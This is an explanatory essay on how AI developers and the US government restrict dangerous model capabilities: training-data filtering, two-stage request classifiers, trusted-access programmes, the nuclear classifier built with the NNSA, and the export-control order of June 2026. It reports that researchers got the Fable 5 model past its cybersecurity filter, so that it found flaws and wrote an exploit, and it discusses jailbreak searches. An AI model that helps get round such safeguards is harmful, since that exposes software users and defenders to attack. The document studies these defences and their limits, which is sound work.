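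Outsiders can seldom judge how well companies handle this trade-off. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind "Deep Ignorance", said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Companies also differ in what they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for other specific harms to future training.

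The researchers who most need a subject that was filtered out can sometimes restore it themselves. The low cost of retraining makes filtering a weak barrier against attackers, but a virology laboratory could also retrain an open-weight model for its own use. Localisation is tidier because a company trains once, keeps the full model on its own servers for vetted users and gives everyone else a version without the sensitive weights.

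O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement. A filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies, so a company could keep the sensitive facts in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The facts would then be in documents again, where ordinary access rules can protect them. This might work for virology, but it would do little about software attacks, because a model that programs well can find flaws without looking anything up.

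## Can harmful requests be told from legitimate ones?

A company that can't remove a dangerous skill from its model can still control its use. It can screen each request with a filter or check who the user is, and the leading companies now do both. Either method works only while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the clearest example because they are the same model under two names. Fable 5 was available to the public, with a filter that diverted most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filter, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to give biologists the same model with the biology and chemistry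 filter off and the cybersecurity filter on.

In the notation used earlier, y = f(x; w), both products have the same architecture f and weights w. They differ only in which inputs x the company lets through, and from whom. They perform alike when the filter does not interrupt. On a benchmark of scientific work, for instance, the later Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks that the filter interrupted.

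### How a filter decides

The filter on Fable 5.1, the September version, has two stages, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for cybersecurity. The first is a probe that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. It screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those exchanges, and whether they are blocked depends on both its assessment and the probe's result. Anthropic explained when it introduced the design that the first stage can use little compute and be oversensitive, because a mistake there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

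Neither stage can detect why someone wants an answer, so the filter sorts requests by type of task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides security requests into benign ones; clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits; and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws. At launch the filter blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests, along with many that were probably benign, a buffer Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through, and someone who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only something harmless.

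In September, Anthropic changed which requests it allows. Fable 5.1 will search source code, the text that programmers write, for flaws for any user, but it will not search a compiled binary, the machine-readable version that customers usually receive. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs and attackers often don't, so the form of the program is evidence of the user's purpose, but not proof. Anyone can read the source code of OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw, while a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought may have only the binary.

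### The nuclear filter

Anthropic built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. They began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It had to write the list in a form it could share with a private company, because the people who know best which details are dangerous are not allowed to reveal them.

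Testing was similarly difficult because the NNSA could not disclose its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated both worrying and harmless artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the filter and repeated the process.

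In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are enough to estimate how many harmless prompts the test contained. If h is the share of harmful prompts, and every error was a harmful prompt that the filter missed, then

(1 − 0.948) × h = 1 − 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

About 27% of the prompts were therefore harmless, or roughly 80 if the test used 300. A filter that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The perfect score is good news, but the true false-alarm rate could still be a few per cent.

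The filter did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. People were discussing nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East, and the filter flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the filter worked well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

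### Biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the models could now do more of the scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 could predict better than specialised protein models how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had explicitly trained it for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

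Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two older examples of the overlap between legitimate and dangerous work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the microbe it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Skilled attackers can use this overlap to present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

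In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules in more detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. The new filter was better at recognising subjects that few attackers care about, but Anthropic had not found a way to tell a vaccine developer from an attacker who asks the same question.

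Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, had a similar complaint. He told the trade publication CSO that in his initial tests, Fable 5 had diverted routine defensive work, including incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics. CSO remarked that if others had the same experience, the filter might be detecting the subject of a request rather than malicious intent. This is one expert's impression, but *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, also said the filters looked "quite sensitive". Anthropic estimated at launch that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes users who never ask about security.

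Anthropic made the cybersecurity filter stricter before loosening it. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the filter, and their report led to a government order that took both models offline for more than two weeks in June. Anthropic then trained a new filter that stopped the method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said many weaker models could find the same flaws, which would mean that users lost some legitimate help for little extra safety. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but others could check its claim.

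ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 cut false alarms by 60%. According to the September system card, the company tested this by taking real security-related sessions from two older models, having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measuring how many of these each filter would have blocked. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the looser filter on Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker attack skills. On a separate set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's filter reached the top of the scale.

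No filter will stop every determined attacker. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

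### Are nuclear requests easier to sort?

Harmful requests are probably easier to tell from legitimate ones when they concern nuclear weapons than when they concern software flaws. Few people outside government laboratories have a legitimate need for the details of a nuclear weapon, and those who do should not be asking a public chatbot. The Department of Energy has also spent decades deciding which nuclear facts are sensitive, so Anthropic could ask an agency which ones to protect. Nobody keeps a comparable list for software flaws, and any such list would soon be incomplete. Even for nuclear information, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that a company may struggle to tell a nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

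The published tests cannot settle the matter, because they measured different things.

| Filter | Test material | Who judged the right answer | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2025 | More than 300 artificial prompts | The NNSA checked the labels | 94.8% | None in the test, some in real use |
| Biology, Fable 5, August 2026 | Anthropic's tests across its products | Anthropic, with advice on the rules from experts | Anthropic says harmful and dual-use research still generally triggers it | Diversions fell by about 85% |
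| Cybersecurity, Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Harmful examples, and real sessions from older models | A language model graded the real sessions | Top of the scale | 60% fewer, by Anthropic's count |

A percentage reduction is hard to compare with a rate, since a filter can improve by 85% and still make more mistakes than another filter. Results also depend on how clear the test examples are. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial nuclear prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and that real conversations were messier. A cybersecurity filter might also do very well on 300 clear examples.

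The largest difference is in what counts as a mistake. The system card defines a false positive as a use that the filter "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block ambiguous tasks, such as writing an exploit, for the general public, so when the filter stops an honest security tester from writing one, the company counts that as a correct decision. The nuclear filter turns away fewer such people, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for weapon details. There are many such people in cybersecurity and biology, and much of the harm to them is never counted as an error.

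### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

Even an accurate filter will flag mostly innocent people if harmful requests are rare enough. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches, and a the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is harmful and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The number of innocent requests it flags would depend on its false-alarm rate.

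| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 95 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 11 |

A better detection rate would barely change the last column. Catching all 100 harmful requests at the lower false-alarm rate would still mean flagging about ten innocent requests for every harmful one. To make flags more reliable, a developer has to reduce false alarms, and showing that they are rare takes a very large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The nuclear test had perhaps 80 harmless conversations, too few to show which row of the table applies.

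Flagging a request only when two filters both flag it reduces false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will wrongly flag only 0.01%. But if each catches 95% of harmful requests, the pair will catch only about 90%. In practice, their mistakes will also overlap, because filters are likely to misclassify the same conversations. The summaries that cleared the conversations about the Middle East worked because they supplied context that the nuclear filter lacked.

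The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A 1% false alarm rate may be tolerable if the user still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model. It would be indefensible if every flagged user lost their account or was reported to the police, since about 999 of every 1,000 would be innocent. False alarms also fall unevenly, because someone who investigates break-ins for a living may trigger the filter every day and a poet may never trigger it.

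### Checking who is asking

Trusted access adds evidence that a request alone does not contain. Two people may ask for the same exploit in the same words, but one may be able to prove that they work for a bank's security team.

Vetting some users also makes it easier to filter requests from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people want an exploit and ten of them are criminals. If the company vets 900 of the honest ones and serves them separately, 100 people remain and the share of criminals rises from 1% to 10%. A strict filter on the public version then blocks fewer honest users for each attack it stops. These numbers are invented too, and the benefit shrinks if most honest users never apply or do not qualify.

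Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, in April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many other people depend on, so a repair by one partner could protect people without access to Mythos Preview. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. By August the expansion focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic was working on it with the US government.

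Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized Access level. Biologists waited longer for access. In a post about support for scientists, Anthropic wrote that biology and chemistry researchers would still have to use its Opus models, and that it had only just enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme. Those researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

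OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a set of security tools and access levels that it introduced in May 2026. It currently has two levels of trusted access. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a system to test its defences, and for controlled research on flaws. OpenAI relaxes the limits on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users, and it requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Even approved users get the ordinary safeguards until somebody switches Daybreak on.

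OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, their organisation and its security expertise, and the defensive work they plan. It also considers whether they can strengthen security more widely. A contract or purchase does not guarantee admission. Users must have permission to test systems they do not own, but OpenAI cannot confirm it from the wording of a request, so it must rely partly on the user's promise.

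The Atomic Energy Commission's 1955 permits, which let selected businesses see Restricted Data, worked similarly to trusted access. A company that runs trusted access can revoke it, whereas an engineer who has read a secret report still knows what was in it. But the Commission was a public body acting under a statute, while Anthropic and OpenAI write most of their own rules, and some of the people they turn away may work for their competitors.

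### Who is left out

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. The restriction on Red excludes independent researchers, who find many flaws in other people's software. A small firm may have honest staff but lack the security controls or paperwork of a large bank. Companies also cannot share their Daybreak access with customers, so a firm that wants to build it into a security product has to seek a separate partnership.

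Some organisations that qualify may object to the monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps all traffic on its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that nobody will keep such records. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the records on the customer's side, and some customers of the cyber programme can keep an existing exemption until it is ready.

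Vetting also leaves some risk, because an employee of a trusted company can turn to crime or a thief can steal a trusted account. Admitting more organisations gives more defenders access but also creates more accounts to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept some safeguards for vetted users, which limits the damage but will still block some legitimate requests.

### Open weights

Request filters and trusted access both depend on a server that the developer controls, so neither restrains someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

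One of the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 is meant to detect distillation, in which someone collects large numbers of a model's answers and uses them to train another model. Anthropic worries that a rival could acquire much of Fable 5's ability this way and release it without safeguards. Other developers can also reach the same abilities through their own research, which a filter on Claude cannot prevent.

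A filter's value therefore depends on how far its model is ahead of those that anyone can download. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, it found that other models could also find them. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of several Kimi models. Blocking Fable 5 from finding such flaws inconveniences honest users and hardly hinders an attacker who can use another model. A filter can still delay the harder attacks that only the leading models can carry out, giving defenders time to make repairs.

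## Can United States law restrict an AI model or AI research?

Companies write most of the rules for request filters and trusted access, and can relax those rules. A government that wants firmer limits needs legal authority. American officials can classify the government's own AI work, and they may have a legal claim to control nuclear weapons data inside a private model, but Congress has passed no law for making private AI research secret. Officials have instead used export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone.

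### Classifying the government's own information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs ordinary national-security secrets. It lets an official classify information only under four conditions:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
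4. The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage.

AI research could often meet the third condition, which covers scientific and technological matters related to national security. But the second condition excludes most of it, because the government does not own or control it. If an intelligence agency trains a model on intercepted messages, officials can classify the weights. Anthropic's notes on how it trained Mythos 5 belong to Anthropic, so they do not meet the second condition, however dangerous they might be in the wrong hands.

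The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, so an agency does not gain control just by receiving a copy. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

Contracts can make private work subject to the classification order. A company that does research for the government can agree to keep the results secret, and its staff can get clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration could also classify its own findings about Claude without classifying Claude itself.

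The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers some private inventions by letting the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. But a company that treats its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file a patent application for them, so the government has no application to restrict.

### Could a model be born secret?

The Atomic Energy Act applies regardless of who owns the information. Restricted Data are secret from the moment anyone creates them, and Zhang and Henderson argue that "anyone" could include an AI developer. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its developer may have communicated Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources.

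Zhang and Henderson distinguish open-weight models from models that run on a company's server. A company with a server can filter its model's outputs, so perhaps only those outputs would be secret. The developer of an open-weight model has no such filter. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights, or the part that holds the secrets, might be born secret as soon as training encoded the information.

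This is plausible for a model that has memorised a leaked design and can recite it, because its weights contain a scrambled copy, much as an encrypted file would. It is less plausible for a model that learned only open physics and engineering but can work out a design when asked, because the design does not exist until the model writes it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment similarly used an unclassified education to produce a design that was secret.

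In either case, it would be hard to identify which weights were secret. Researchers have confined nuclear physics to a removable group of weights in a small experimental model, but ordinary training spreads what a model learns across all its weights. A government that wanted to keep the nuclear part secret would probably have to suppress the entire model, including unrelated abilities such as translating French. Developers could reduce this risk by filtering weapons information out of the training data.

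A criminal case would also need evidence that the developer meant to harm the United States or had reason to expect that harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own warnings could serve as evidence. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed the world was substantially closer to serious risks from AI in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a court accepted such warnings as evidence, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them.

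The company might not know that it had broken the law. Its staff normally lack clearances, so they can't tell a correct weapon design from a convincing but wrong one. Zhang and Henderson think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer and evaluate its model. But under the Department of Energy's rule on private research, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to announce any decision to classify what the evaluators found. If the model was already public, everyone with a copy would learn from the announcement that it was worth searching.

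Mark and Scher explain that prosecuting a leak can also force the government to reveal more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks informally. Prosecutors also tend to prefer espionage law to the Atomic Energy Act. For example, they used espionage law against Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008, even though the documents he was accused of passing to an Israeli agent included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

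No public case has tested the theory on an AI developer. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds so that developers know when a model might be covered. They also think the Act may override state laws on the same subject, such as the nuclear parts of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But they doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can get models that reconstruct nuclear secrets.

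Even if the theory succeeded, it would cover only nuclear information, so a model that designs viruses or finds flaws in operating systems would be outside the Act.

### Why a wider law would need Congress

A president could not extend the born-secret rule to AI by executive order. Mark and Scher think classifying research and licensing models are both sound policies, but they conclude that no existing agency has the power to do either.

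Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for an agency to regulate AI under an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly consider its regulation a major question.

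Existing laws are poorly suited to restricting AI models or research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards for AI but cannot punish companies that ignore them. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct supplies towards national defence. Mark and Scher argue that Congress meant it to secure goods for the government, and that it does not cover keeping them from others.

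A new agency might also be too slow. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take up to 90 more days to review the final version. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and respond to comments. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Congress could waive some of these steps, and agencies can sometimes skip public comment on military matters or in emergencies.

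### Prior restraint

Congress would then face the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop people from publishing. They usually prefer to allow publication and address any unlawful harm afterwards.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat this phrase as the standard a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet. The case also shows that classification alone does not stop a newspaper from publishing, since the documents were already classified and the government still had to ask a court to block them.

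Most AI research would not meet this standard. Suppose a paper describes a more efficient way to train models. Before the paper could lead to harm, a reader would have to obtain chips and data, train a model, find that it has a dangerous skill and use that skill against someone. Each step takes time and may fail, so the harm would hardly be direct or immediate. The government had a stronger argument in *The Progressive*, the hydrogen-bomb case, because everyone knew what the weapon could do, but it still won only a preliminary order.

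Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The evidence is stronger now, since Mythos Preview has built working attacks on widely used software. But this evidence is about what a finished model can do, so it would be a stronger argument for limiting a model's release than for banning papers about training methods.

Courts tolerate licences more readily than outright bans. They may uphold a licensing system for speech if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. If a court decided that a safety rule restricted speech on particular subjects, such as instructions for biological weapons, the government would also have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

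Mark and Scher think a legal restriction might succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The Court accepted that any support, even peaceful training, could free up a group's resources for violence, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher compare this to an open-weight model that would make a terrorist group's work cheaper. The comparison has limits because the charity was working directly with known groups, while someone who publishes weights makes them available to anyone and may have no contact with any terrorist.

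### What happened with cryptography

The United States has already tried to restrict privately developed mathematics and software with both civilian and military uses. One example is cryptography, the study of codes, which protects bank transfers as well as military orders. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, would have preferred to keep secret.

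In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break export law. The next year the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to order George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had applied to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

The NSA and the universities then tried a compromise. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse, which avoided the constitutional problem. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The review came too late to contain the most important ideas. Several years earlier, researchers had published the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers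 communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A voluntary review of AI papers would also come too late, and it would have no influence over authors abroad.

Officials controlled encryption software through export licences, sometimes with odd results. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a disk containing code printed in the book.

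Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export law restricted encryption systems but not hash functions, and Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. A district court ruled that his source code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

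The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and early in 2000 the government relaxed its rules on published source code. The larger group never ruled, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case set no binding precedent.

Mark and Scher use the case to distinguish an AI system's training algorithms from its weights. People write training algorithms in programming languages, teach them in universities and discuss them, so courts would probably protect them as speech. Weights are more like compiled code, which people can hardly read, and nobody discusses them one number at a time. The panel limited its decision to source code, so this argument about weights is an inference that has not been tested on a large model.

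Other courts have considered what software does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that the government may take the code's practical function into account. In 2008, a district court in Arizona let a prosecution proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code was speech.

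The government therefore probably has more legal room to restrict weights than to restrict papers. That room is useful because the weights contain the working capability. But the Constitution best protects papers and source code, and a company with enough chips may be able to use them to train an equivalent model.

### From reporting rules to a control on weights

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious security risk. "Dual-use" here was closer to the benefit-harm sense than to the civil-military one. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so Claude Fable 5 would probably have qualified despite its filter.

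The order used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing such models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and their red-teaming results, but it did not forbid anyone to build or release one. Until officials wrote a more precise test, whether a company had to report depended on how much computing power it used.

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

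C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A model with 500 billion weights would reach it with about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as a token. By the formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold but about a fiftieth of the general one.

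A rule based on computing is easy to apply because developers know how much they have used. But a developer with a better training method may get the same capability with less computing. The lower biological threshold was an attempt to account for a model's subject as well as the amount of computing.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out. According to Mark and Scher, nobody had challenged the order in court by then, though critics argued that the Defense Production Act did not support it.

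Also in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on advanced chips and on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted weights that the developer had published, as export law generally does for published technology. It therefore restricted the transfer of closed models abroad but could not prevent an American company from publishing the same kind of model for anyone in the world to download.

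The exemption makes some sense, because an export control cannot keep something from foreigners once anyone can download it, and a ban on publication would have raised the First Amendment question. But the exemption also let the developer decide whether the control would apply, by choosing whether to publish.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

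### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws and a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

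The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later said the trigger was the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's filter. In one case, the model had found a flaw and written code to show how an attacker could exploit it.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Checking account holders would not have been enough, because other companies had built Claude into their own products. The National Law Review warned that an American firm's software might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

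Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It didn't mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first because the government knew who its users were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

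The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filter. Both models were available again on 1 July, though Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Fortune, 2026), writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No statute requires government approval for a new AI model, but Anthropic had effectively needed it for 18 days.

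### A model as technology and access as an export

The Commerce Department often notifies a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has regularly done this for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern specific customers, so an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

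In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported skill at attacking software gave officials some factual basis for the second ground, but it found no precedent for using that ground against every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose.

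The letter depended on two new legal claims. The first was that an AI model is controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights, while the letter covered the whole model. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. The regulations do mention "models" in their definition of technology, but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before Claude existed.

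The second claim was that letting a person use a model over the internet exports the model. In the notation used earlier, y = f(x; w), a user in Toronto sends the input x and receives the output y, while the weights w stay on the server in the United States. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an export happened when w left the country, whereas under the June letter the user's access was enough to count as an export.

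This contradicted the Commerce Department's published advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Cloud-computing companies had relied on that advice for years. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that authority.

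Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had focused on the model's outputs. An exploit sent to a foreign user is information, and export rules already cover some technology for developing intrusion software. Those rules exempt information shared to disclose or repair a flaw, so the government has recognised in law that the same details can help both attackers and defenders. But a control on outputs would require Anthropic to identify harmful answers, which its filter already does unreliably. A ban on all foreign users avoided that problem by blocking harmless requests too.

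### Was the order justified?

The government never published a full defence of the order, but one could reasonably defend it as follows. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only Fable's safeguards kept its most dangerous capabilities from the public. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, criminals or foreign intelligence services might have used it within days, while an ordinary rule would have taken months. Officials could restore access to a model later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or power company.

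Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no model resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and it wanted Congress to create a transparent process with clear technical standards.

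The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written an exploit, and all eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. These are a company's tests of its own product, but Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

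However, officials did not have that evidence when they issued the order, so a short suspension might have been reasonable even if the danger later proved small. In a sensible emergency process, they would still have told Anthropic what the problem was and what it had to do to get the models back.

The order's focus on foreign nationals is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and Anthropic stopped American criminals only because it could not tell them from foreigners. The order also locked out foreign employees who were repairing software for American companies. Export law commonly uses nationality, but it is a poor guide to whether someone intends to attack a computer.

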